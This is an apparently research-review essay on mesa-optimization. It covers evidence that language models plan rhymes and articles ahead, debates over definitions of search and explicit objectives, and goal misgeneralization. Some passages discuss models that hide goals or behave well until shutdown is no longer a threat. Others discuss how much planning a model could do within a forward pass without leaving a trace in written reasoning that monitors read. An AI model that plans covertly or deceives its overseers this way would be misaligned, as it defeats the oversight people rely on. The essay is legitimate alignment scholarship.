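The claim to have found an agentic mesa-optimizer is therefore reasonable if an objective can be spread over many local values and partly built into how they change. On a stricter reading of "explicitly represented", the network only partly meets the condition. A better test of its goal would use levels that reward something correlated with pushing boxes onto targets in training, instead of the pushing itself, and check which of the two the network's paths lead to.

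## Planning ahead for words in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but some texts seem to require preparation. To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could write the line word by word and find a rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and then write a line that leads up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, sometimes chooses the rhyming word first.

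### The rhyme experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's feedforward layers using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as a particular word or sound. They then computed an attribution graph from these features, which shows how the features raise or lower one another's activations and influence the output.

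Important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" several words later. The researchers had expected features for rhyme and features for meaning to combine just before the last word.

The graph describes an imitation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probability of the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break.

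The features also influenced the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the last one. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one result: "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "delight", for example, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so an added feature can override the rhyme. One of the published lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

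### What the method leaves unexplained

The detailed account covers one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. More generally, they estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

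The graphs also leave out part of the computation. They treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, so they can show that information moved from the line break to a later word, but not why an attention head read from the line break. They represent any difference between the model and its imitation as "error nodes", which the researchers cannot interpret.

The 70% figure comes from steering, so it is weaker evidence about normal operation than the effect of suppressing features that were already active. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds that Lindsey and colleagues do not report the strength of their interventions. Because the model and the transcoder are both proprietary, nobody outside Anthropic has checked the experiment from start to finish.

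### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Other researchers had looked for planning by training probes to predict a model's future words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe is not evidence of a plan. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, even though the model only has to add 2 each time. A model that always writes the same word would be even easier to predict.

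Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in a more realistic task. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from activations at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the different animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the model usually still introduced the original one. The models may have worked out the original animal again from the rest of the prompt, which the patch left unchanged. But the information the probes had found apparently had little effect on which animal the models introduced.

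Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for what they call latent planning, which takes place in a model's activations and not in written reasoning:

1. **Forward planning.** A representation of a word or concept causes the model to write it later, beyond the next token.
2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" comes next whatever the capital is called. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku meet both, since they affect both the comparison and the last word.

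### Preparation as a by-product

Wu, Morris and Levine asked in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) why activations contain information that is useful for later tokens. One explanation is pre-caching, where a model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help further on. The other is that the features most useful for the next token, which they call breadcrumbs, also happen to be useful later.

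Ordinary training can lead to pre-caching, where a model computes information at one position only because it helps predict later tokens. This is possible because an error on a late token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained without this influence, a method they call myopic training. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. The results on natural text better fitted the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones, although pre-caching increased with model size.

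Backward planning can arise because the planned word helps predict the next word, or because it will help predict later ones, which is called pre-caching. A model that represents "accountant" before writing the article can immediately use it to choose "an" over "a", so even myopic training would reward this. A "rabbit" feature at the line break seems less useful for predicting the next word, "His", so it looks more like pre-caching.

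### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used the choice of article as a simple test of planning. They gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions, 105 of which called for "an".

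Every model did well when the answer was "a", but this means little because "a" is much more common than "an". The two smallest models never chose "an". When "an" was correct, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes chose it, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for the coming noun that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures, including some in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a".

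A feature for "accountant" might also raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, and the effects became much weaker. The noun features therefore seem to work largely through other features that select the article, as expected under backward planning.

The smaller models sometimes had the planned word but still chose the wrong word before it. In another task, the prompt described five dogs, of which four left, and the model had to continue "Now there" with "is 1". The small models could work out the number but often chose the wrong verb, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb. In a Spanish task that required "el" or "la", however, no model chose "la" correctly more than about 60% of the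 time, and changing the noun features had little effect. The size at which planning becomes reliable depends on the task.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found that models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters also anticipate the noun when they choose an article. The models' embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, contained a direction that separated words by their first sound. A classifier that learned this direction from words with regular spelling also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

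Kim and Lee then made up 500 tokens by sampling new embeddings and put them into a Chinese sentence for the models to translate. Varying the embeddings only along the sound direction shifted the models from "a" towards "an". Kim and Lee report that the models predict the noun just before the article and use its sound to choose the article.

Kim and Lee's result is compatible with the 14-billion-parameter threshold in Qwen-3. Their translation prompt contained the noun, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's models had to infer it from a description. Kim and Lee also measured a shift in preference, which a model can show without choosing correctly on most prompts. Their models, like the small Qwen models, had a stronger preference for "a".

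### Rhyming couplets in Qwen-3

Couplets require preparation further in advance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, it usually began the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused attention heads to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

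Hanna and Ameisen tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written under this intervention and removed the last word of each. If the remaining words suited the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily after these lines than after the original ones. With the intervention still in place, it did equally well after both. The intervention had changed the words before the rhyme, but apparently not in a way that made the rhyme easier to find.

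The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the models continued ordinary stories. The models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the feature's word, and the larger models did so more often.

### Measuring planning in 23 models

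Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and report implicit planning in all of them. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activations at the end of first lines with that sound. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they added the vector

v = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

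to one layer at a single position. When the first line ended in "brick", Gemma2 9B, an open model from Google, preferred to end the second line with "every trick". With the vector added, it preferred "sun and rain". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one.

The test for backward planning removed the first line and the last word of the second. The model then had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without "brick" in its input. If it still chose a rhyme for "brick", such as "trick", more often than chance, the earlier words in the second line must have been leading to that rhyme. All the models passed this test, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

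Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter criterion than Maar and colleagues by testing whether a steered line helped the model more than the original line when the new rhyme was already active. Maar and colleagues tested whether the line alone made the rhyme more likely than chance. One or two words can be enough to pass that test, since "sun and" already makes "rain" likely.

The two sets of results may therefore describe the same behaviour. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads usually influenced the output near the end of the line, as one would expect if the model prepares a short closing phrase rather than the whole line.

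Maar and colleagues also steered models between answers such as "elephant" and "whale". The choice of "a" or "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. This is weaker evidence for planning than it appears, because every pair combined a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering vector may have contained information about the article as well as the noun.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B addressed a similar problem. The model had to say how many keys were left, and steering was meant to change "are 3" to "is 1". On one prompt, steering changed the answer to 1 in 58% of samples, whereas writing "is" into the prompt never did, so the steering vector must have contained more than the verb. Averaged over the test questions, though, steering changed the number from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases.

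### Where the rhyme information is used

Steering at the last word of the first line doesn't show whether the rhyme sound there represents a future word or just the word the model has read. Replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt would also change the next line, but that wouldn't make the word in the prompt a plan. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested probes on 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the token after it. But in ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

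Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" and patched in activations from the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
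| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched its layers one at a time, the last word had a strong effect in the early layers. Around layer 30, that effect fell sharply as the effect of the line break rose. They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. In the other models, the rhyme was readable at the line break, but the information there had almost no effect.

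The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. It measured only the final rhyme, so it provides evidence about forward planning but not about whether the preceding words suited the rhyme. But Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Size alone can't explain this pattern, since a 9-billion-parameter model used the line break and a 70-billion-parameter one did not.

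Jacopin repeated the intervention from the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. It worked almost exclusively at the final token before the rhyme, where adding a feature can push a word directly into the output. An effect confined to one position is therefore not enough to show planning, because the distance between that position and the word also matters.

When Jacopin intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. His search for features favoured those that directly promote a word, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. To check for this, he also replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without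 the replacement.

Jacopin argues that these results limit where the Claude finding applies, not that they refute it. This seems right, because his models were small and several larger ones also don't use the line break. His tests and those of Kim and Lee, both from September 2026, used models with at most 3 billion parameters. The evidence from commercial models still seems to rest mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now two years old. Planning generally increased with size in the open models, so newer commercial models may plan further ahead, but this is an extrapolation.

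### The four questions

In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, so Claude 3.5 Haiku represented at least two candidates. The open models often seem to represent a rhyme sound, which narrows the choice without specifying a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "night" or "light" specifically, the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

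Sometimes the prompt specifies the word a sentence must end with, so writing towards that word doesn't require comparing possible endings. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a model that can write a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope" on request, and almost always gets the length exactly right for sentences of up to ten words.

*Before the Choice* (2026) cites evidence from probes that a model's activations also contain information about correct continuations it never writes. The model may have worked out these alternatives, but the paper cautions that the information may also come from how the model represents the task or from the probe's own reconstruction.

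The most obvious score for a candidate word is how strongly its feature is active. The sound of "it" strengthens the features for both "rabbit" and "habit", and other features of the first line could favour one of them. Scoring words this way does not amount to search, since every language model scores possible next tokens and an image classifier scores possible labels in the same way. A more convincing criterion would rate each ending by how well the model could write a line that leads to it, but none of these experiments found such a rating.

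The suppression and injection experiments show that the active word features affect the output. It is less clear that the model compares the candidates. It might have activated them separately, as with the two lines of play in Leela, so that "habit" was just what remained when "rabbit" was suppressed. Researchers could test this by gradually strengthening "habit" relative to "rabbit" and checking whether the whole line changes when "habit" becomes stronger.

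Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining gives models only a weak incentive to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict the noun. Reinforcement learning may create a stronger incentive, because a model trained this way has to continue from its own mistakes. Maar and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions generally scored higher on planning than versions without this training.

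There is little sign that the models choose words by a criterion that could diverge from the training loss. A word that rhymes and makes sense is also a likely word in the texts they learned to predict. Hanna and Ameisen note that latent planning could help a model pursue a secret goal without revealing it in writing, but they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3.

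## Whether the findings match the original definition

Researchers who agree about what happens inside these networks can still disagree about whether any of them is a mesa-optimizer. The 2019 definition depends on terms such as "searching" and "explicitly represented", and optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", as Hubinger put it on AXRP. The findings might vindicate the original concept or show that it needs refining. They might also matter less than they seem to, because a network can pursue the wrong goal without searching for anything.

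### Vindication

The case that the findings match the original definition rests mainly on the transformers that fit regressions. If one of these networks takes repeated gradient steps, it moves through a space of possible regression weights, which are in effect the weights of a small temporary model. The steps lower the squared error, and no programmer wrote them. Since Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a search, this seems to fit the wording of their definition.

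When the first regression paper appeared, readers on AI alignment forums disagreed about this argument. Some took the paper as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist. Others replied that the network never computes the squared error and so can't represent it explicitly. They distinguished a program that can take the derivative of any function from one that calculates a single fixed formula, which happens to be the derivative of something. The attention layer is the second kind of program.

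In the earlier worked example, the first step multiplied each error by its input and changed the weight by 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. Minimizing the absolute error instead would make the layer less sensitive to outliers. The step would then use only the sign of each error, so the change would be 0.1 × (1×1 + 1×2) = 0.3. A linear layer can't convert a number into its sign, so no setting of its weights would produce this step, and a researcher would have to build a different layer.

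The critics concluded that calling the layer an optimizer is uninformative, because any program's behaviour maximizes some function. Even a brick can be assigned a behavioural objective in this way.

This objection seems too strong. A programmer who writes gradient descent for linear regression usually types in the same fixed formula, and few people would deny that the resulting program optimizes. The squared error is also more useful to an observer than the brick's invented objective, because the observer can use it to predict how the layer will respond to new examples and when its steps will be too large. Still, whether these layers fit the definition depends on how one reads "explicitly represented". If it means a separate objective that one could swap for another, they don't fit.

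Another objection was that the regression networks have a harmless kind of objective. Most of the worry about mesa-optimizers concerns systems that score actions by their consequences in the world. For such a system, acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown could raise the score of almost any plan. Squared error on a list of examples creates no such incentive, because the examples are fixed and the network can lower the error only by changing the fit. Even if a model's output becomes part of its later input, a gradient step on this error does not make the later data easier to predict.

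Defenders of the vindication reading reply that the definition doesn't mention power or consequences. If it required them, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would not be an optimizer either, and the theory would have no base optimizer. They are right about the wording, but Hubinger and colleagues say that they are particularly concerned about "objective functions and optimization procedures that generalize to the real world", and a least-squares solver is not an example of that.

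The regression findings are evidence against the view that an internal optimization algorithm is too inefficient for training to produce. They provide little evidence about whether training will produce a system with aims in the world. The Sokoban network is more relevant to that question. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents it as an agentic mesa-optimizer, and its path values do depend on where each push would leave a box, although the consequences are confined to a small grid.

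### Refinement: selection and control

Those who want to refine the concept think "optimizer" covers different things. Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 work, distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality and tries again, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system can follow only one course. For example, a heat-seeking missile can't fly a thousand routes and keep the best one, and each turn affects which turns are possible later.

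Demski says that Hubinger and colleagues restricted their definition to selection. This excludes bottle caps, as they intended, but it also excludes thermostats, plants and perhaps guided missiles. A missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. Such a missile represents an objective and acts effectively to reach it, but it has no goal in the 2019 sense because it doesn't search. A chess program does qualify, because it selects among possible moves internally to control the course of a game, where every move counts. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the stage of using internal selection for control.

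The distinction helps classify language models that plan a rhyme. A model that represents "rabbit" at the line break can't take back a word once it has written it. It steers towards the planned word and could reach it without ever comparing two complete lines, which is closer to the missile than to the chess program. By contrast, in-context gradient descent is a form of selection, because only the last set of regression weights affects the prediction.

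Demski is less certain that the two terms sort systems into separate classes. They may instead describe two ways of analysing the same system, both of which are needed for a game-playing AI. One looks inside the system to identify its options and how it evaluates them, while the other measures from the outside how well it achieves something.

The main argument for restricting the definition to selection is that selection should work better in unfamiliar situations. A system that scores its options can score new ones too, whereas a steering rule may stop working. This is plausible, but the difference is a matter of degree, because a steering system such as a good missile can also hit targets in positions that its designers never tried.

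Hubinger and colleagues already allow for much of the refinement reading in the footnote where they doubt whether search is necessary or sufficient. They write there that their ultimate worry is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective". The missile example suggests that search is not necessary for this, and Leela's discarded solutions suggest that it may not be sufficient.

There is also a reason to expect training to favour control. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training might favour search partly because a search procedure takes fewer bits to describe than the long list of responses it replaces. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that this reasoning ignores the computation a search needs. When computation and memory are limited, a search uses some that could have gone into a better policy, and gradient descent's bias towards short descriptions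 is too weak to outweigh that loss. The essay applies this argument only to inner search and allows that training might still favour control.

The argument depends on how good a policy the same budget could produce, which probably varies between tasks. The Sokoban network learned to walk in circles to gain time for computing, even though each step reduced its reward, so the benefit of extra computation apparently outweighed the lost reward in that task.

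### A solver that does not search

Least squares provides a clear test of the definition because it can be solved with or without a search. In the worked example, gradient descent repeatedly revises a candidate weight, moving closer to the best value of 2. A direct solver divides 10 by 5 and gets 2 at once, without ever having a candidate to revise.

Under the 2019 definition, one system is an optimizer and the other, the direct solver, is not. Yet both have the same objective, give nearly the same predictions and respond in the same way to new examples. If such an objective were ever dangerous, the direct solver would be at least as dangerous as the optimizer, because it minimizes the error exactly.

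The boundary between searching for a solution and calculating it with a formula is even less clear than this. With a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1, gradient descent reaches the best weight in a single step, because 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is the same arithmetic as 10/5. With several dimensions, a single gradient step also gives the exact solution if the network first multiplies the gradient by the right matrix. Such a calculation can be described either as the last step of a search or as the use of a formula. The same problem arises with the original mesa-layer, which solves a least-squares problem directly, and MesaNet, which solves it by iteration.

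One could widen the definition to include any system that represents a problem and computes the answer that scores best. But almost any correct program would then qualify, including a calculator, since its answers always score highest for correctness. One could avoid this by requiring a criterion that also ranks wrong answers, as squared error does. This would exclude most arithmetic but keep the direct solver.

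Widening the definition further, to cover any process that reliably ends up in a few target states, would include systems that few people have in mind when they talk about mesa-optimization. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses a popular definition of this kind, from Alex Flint. It works well for an agent that acts on its environment, but it also covers image classifiers, which turn a huge range of noisy inputs into a few possible outputs, layer by layer.

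### Degrees of search, and whether it needs a module

NicholasKees and janus suggest measuring optimization in bits, where finding one solution among 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits, and asking where the bits come from. Suppose a network's learned habits narrow 1,024 possible plans to 4, and the network then scores these 4 and picks the best. The habits have contributed 8 bits and the comparison only 2. Such a network does search, but its scores explain only a small part of what it does. To predict its behaviour, one would also have to know which plans its habits tend to produce.

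People save effort in other ways besides habit. Skilled chess players see familiar groups of pieces as single units, which helps them remember real positions but gives them no advantage with random ones. People also reason about constraints before they consider complete solutions. Someone planning a long trip can work out that they will need a flight before settling the details of the destination. A network that searched in this way might never represent a complete plan. It might compare threats on a chessboard, for example, instead of sequences of moves.

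This makes negative results hard to interpret. NicholasKees and janus point out that if researchers use a linear probe to look for complete candidate plans and find none, they have ruled out only plans in a form that the probe can detect.

An optimizer doesn't have to be a separate part of the network, since "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network. However, NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to be modular, because a search that has to accept many different targets can't have one built into its procedure. A modular design also limits how much a change to one part disrupts the others.

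Transformer layers, however, don't share weights, so a network that used the same evaluation function five times in one forward pass would have to learn it separately in five places. It might instead learn a mixture of heuristics and short stretches of look-ahead, with no separable part that acts as the optimizer. Failing to find a search module is therefore weak evidence that a network does no optimization.

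Such a network may still not meet the requirement for an explicit objective. Many of the findings fall between a clearly explicit objective, such as a target stored as a number, and one that exists only in an observer's description. The regression layers use errors without computing the total error, and the Sokoban network's preference for short paths comes from how quickly paths grow.

The strictest reading of "explicit" seems to exclude human brains, which Hubinger and colleagues use to illustrate their idea. In their analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and brains are mesa-optimizers. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness but produced brains that pursue other things, so people sometimes decide not to have children. But nobody has found an objective function written down in a brain, and in everyday decisions people seem to compare only a few options that come to mind out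 of habit. A definition that excludes humans loses the example that most makes the idea plausible. This counts against the strict reading but doesn't settle the matter, because Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny.

The findings seem to refine the original definition more than they vindicate it. But if optimization comes in degrees, almost every network does a little of it, and claims to have found it are hard to refute. Such claims are informative only if they specify what kind of optimization a network does and how much of its behaviour this explains.

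### Sidestepping: wrong goals without search

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the behaviour that originally worried people and defines its subject without reference to search. A model's goal misgeneralizes if, in a new setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different one. "Capable" here means that a little further tuning would make the model do the intended task well. The definition does not require the model to represent any goal internally.

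In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert bot that visited them in that order. They then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed the bot, skilfully avoiding obstacles, even though its observations included the resulting negative rewards.

Another example involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When the new expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" Researchers can recognize this mistake without looking for a search process inside Gopher.

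Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in feedforward networks that played simple video games. In one game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. They could find this remedy without knowing how the network chose its moves.

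They also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxy goals. Inferring a network's objective from its internal value estimates may therefore misidentify the goal that its actions serve.

Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization in which the model searches with an explicit objective. This isn't quite right, because a mesa-optimizer may have the objective its designers wanted, and then nothing misgeneralizes. The two concepts overlap, but neither contains the other.

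In *malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett gives an example of a system that pursues the wrong goal without search. He imagines a spacecraft that learned to land on pads that were always red. Its program has a few fixed rules that fire the thrusters one way if red is to the left and another way if it is to the right. Given a blue pad and a red crater, the craft would steer competently into the crater. Barnett argues that a much larger collection of such rules could be highly capable, especially if some called on powerful subroutines.

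In the discussion of Barnett's post, Hubinger replied that this more capable agent is just an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. He also thought that a system would need optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett answered that one can attribute an objective to any program, but that doing so here explains less than the program itself does. The disagreement matters in practice because an interpretability tool designed to extract a network's objective would fail on a network that has none.

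Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, gave the behavioural approach some support. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommended a less detailed account he had written, partly because it "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation". He still largely stood by the original ideas.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of studying behaviour alone. They compare a model that does what its designers intended with one that has a different goal but knows that its designers would shut it down for pursuing that goal. Both behave identically in training, so no test of behaviour in training can tell them apart. The concept of goal misgeneralization also does not predict which of the two will emerge. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest using interpretability tools to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, though they note that a model might learn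 to deceive these tools too.

Researchers who try to avoid questions about internal structure therefore end up facing them again, although not necessarily questions about search. When studying deception, they might make more progress by looking for signs that a model represents its own actions as contrary to what people intended. Search would still matter for one type of failure, in which a system plans in advance to behave well until it is safe to stop. Demski suggests that a system without internal selection could be severely misaligned but would not make such a plan. He adds that mesa-optimizers are too poorly understood for much confidence about this.

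### Search in written reasoning

Language models can also search in the text they write. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can propose several approaches, find a fault in one and return to another. They do this over many forward passes, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of the search. If the worry is that AI systems will search for ways to achieve an objective, it seems to apply to these models whatever happens within a single forward pass.

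Whether models that search by writing out candidates are mesa-optimizers depends on what counts as the system. The search is internal if the system includes the text the network writes, but not if the system is a single forward pass, which receives the earlier candidates as input. Including the text seems reasonable, because the Sokoban network also develops its plans over many steps, and its memory is generally counted as part of the network. Written reasoning plays a similar role to that memory, except that people can read it.

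This difference makes the question about a single forward pass important for monitoring. A chain of dependent steps longer than the stack of layers has to go through the written tokens, so the amount of search that fits into the layers determines how much a model could plan without leaving a trace in its text.

If a model can do very little search in a single pass, someone who reads its written reasoning has a good chance of noticing a long plan as it develops. If it can do a lot, the text may mention only the option the model chose. However, the limit on a single pass applies only to successive steps, and a network can still do a lot in parallel, as the path-finding transformers did when they merged reachable sets. Even if a plan leaves a trace in the text, a reader may not understand it, because what a model writes may not accurately describe why it chose something.

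A model may write down all the candidates it considers but not the criterion it uses to choose between them. Suppose that it writes down two plans and then writes that the second is better. The comparison took place in forward passes, and the reason the model gives may not be the one that decided it. A monitor could then see that the model was searching without knowing what criterion it used. Finding that criterion would require the same kind of evidence as in Leela or the Sokoban network, except that the researchers would already know which options the model had compared.

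### Changing the objective as a test

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, by Wentworth, proposes an approach to alignment that also suggests an experiment. It assumes that an AI system has readable internal concepts and a search process whose target researchers can change. They would find the concept for what they want the system to do, find the search process, and make that concept its target. If this worked, the network would have the objective they chose, though they would still have to choose a good one.

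One test would be to change only the represented objective and see whether the network pursues the new one competently. For example, someone might change the Sokoban network's objective to pushing boxes towards a different kind of object. If it planned routes to the new objects as skilfully as it had to the old ones, on levels it had never encountered, this would be strong evidence that it had an internal objective that determined its actions. It would also show that the rest of the network could work with an objective other than the one it learned in training.

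Choosing what to change in the network is difficult. If researchers activated the channels that mark targets on an ordinary floor square, the network might push a box there. But it could be doing so only because it now represented the square as a target, with its goal of pushing boxes onto targets unchanged. Barnett's spacecraft can likewise be described either as mistaken about what a landing pad is or as having a different goal. To change the network's goal, the researchers would have to alter the connection that makes paths start growing from targets, so that paths grew from another kind of object on every level.

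The experiments so far have mostly changed things other than the model's objective. Raising the values at a wall made the Sokoban network plan a route through it, which changed its assessment of an obstacle but not where it planned to put the boxes. Replacing "rabbit" with "green" changed the word a language model was writing towards, but not its criterion for choosing words. The maze agent trained to find cheese had redundant, scattered representations of its goals, so changing one would leave others in place.

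A network could also fail the test even though it searched. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle pursue a different aim, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Stockfish would still be searching, but it would search badly because its methods for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

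Responding to a similar objection, Wentworth argued that some heuristics suit an environment rather than a single goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a target is a useful guide whatever the target is, and a system can derive it by ignoring the walls. A fair test would therefore begin with new objectives for which the network's existing heuristics are still useful, then move to less familiar ones to see how much its competence depends on the original objective.

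A network could pass this test without searching. A thermostat would pass, because turning its dial changes its objective, and it then regulates to the new temperature as well as it did to the old one without comparing alternatives. A missile that steers by formula would pass too. The test can identify a represented objective that guides behaviour, but researchers would need separate evidence that the network compares candidates. For someone worried about AI systems that competently pursue the wrong thing, finding the objective may matter more than finding search.

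No clear line separates changing a network's objective from building a new network. The regression layer would need a different design to switch to absolute error, while another network might contain a single value that switches it between several objectives. The evidence for a separate objective is strongest when a small change redirects competent behaviour across many different situations.
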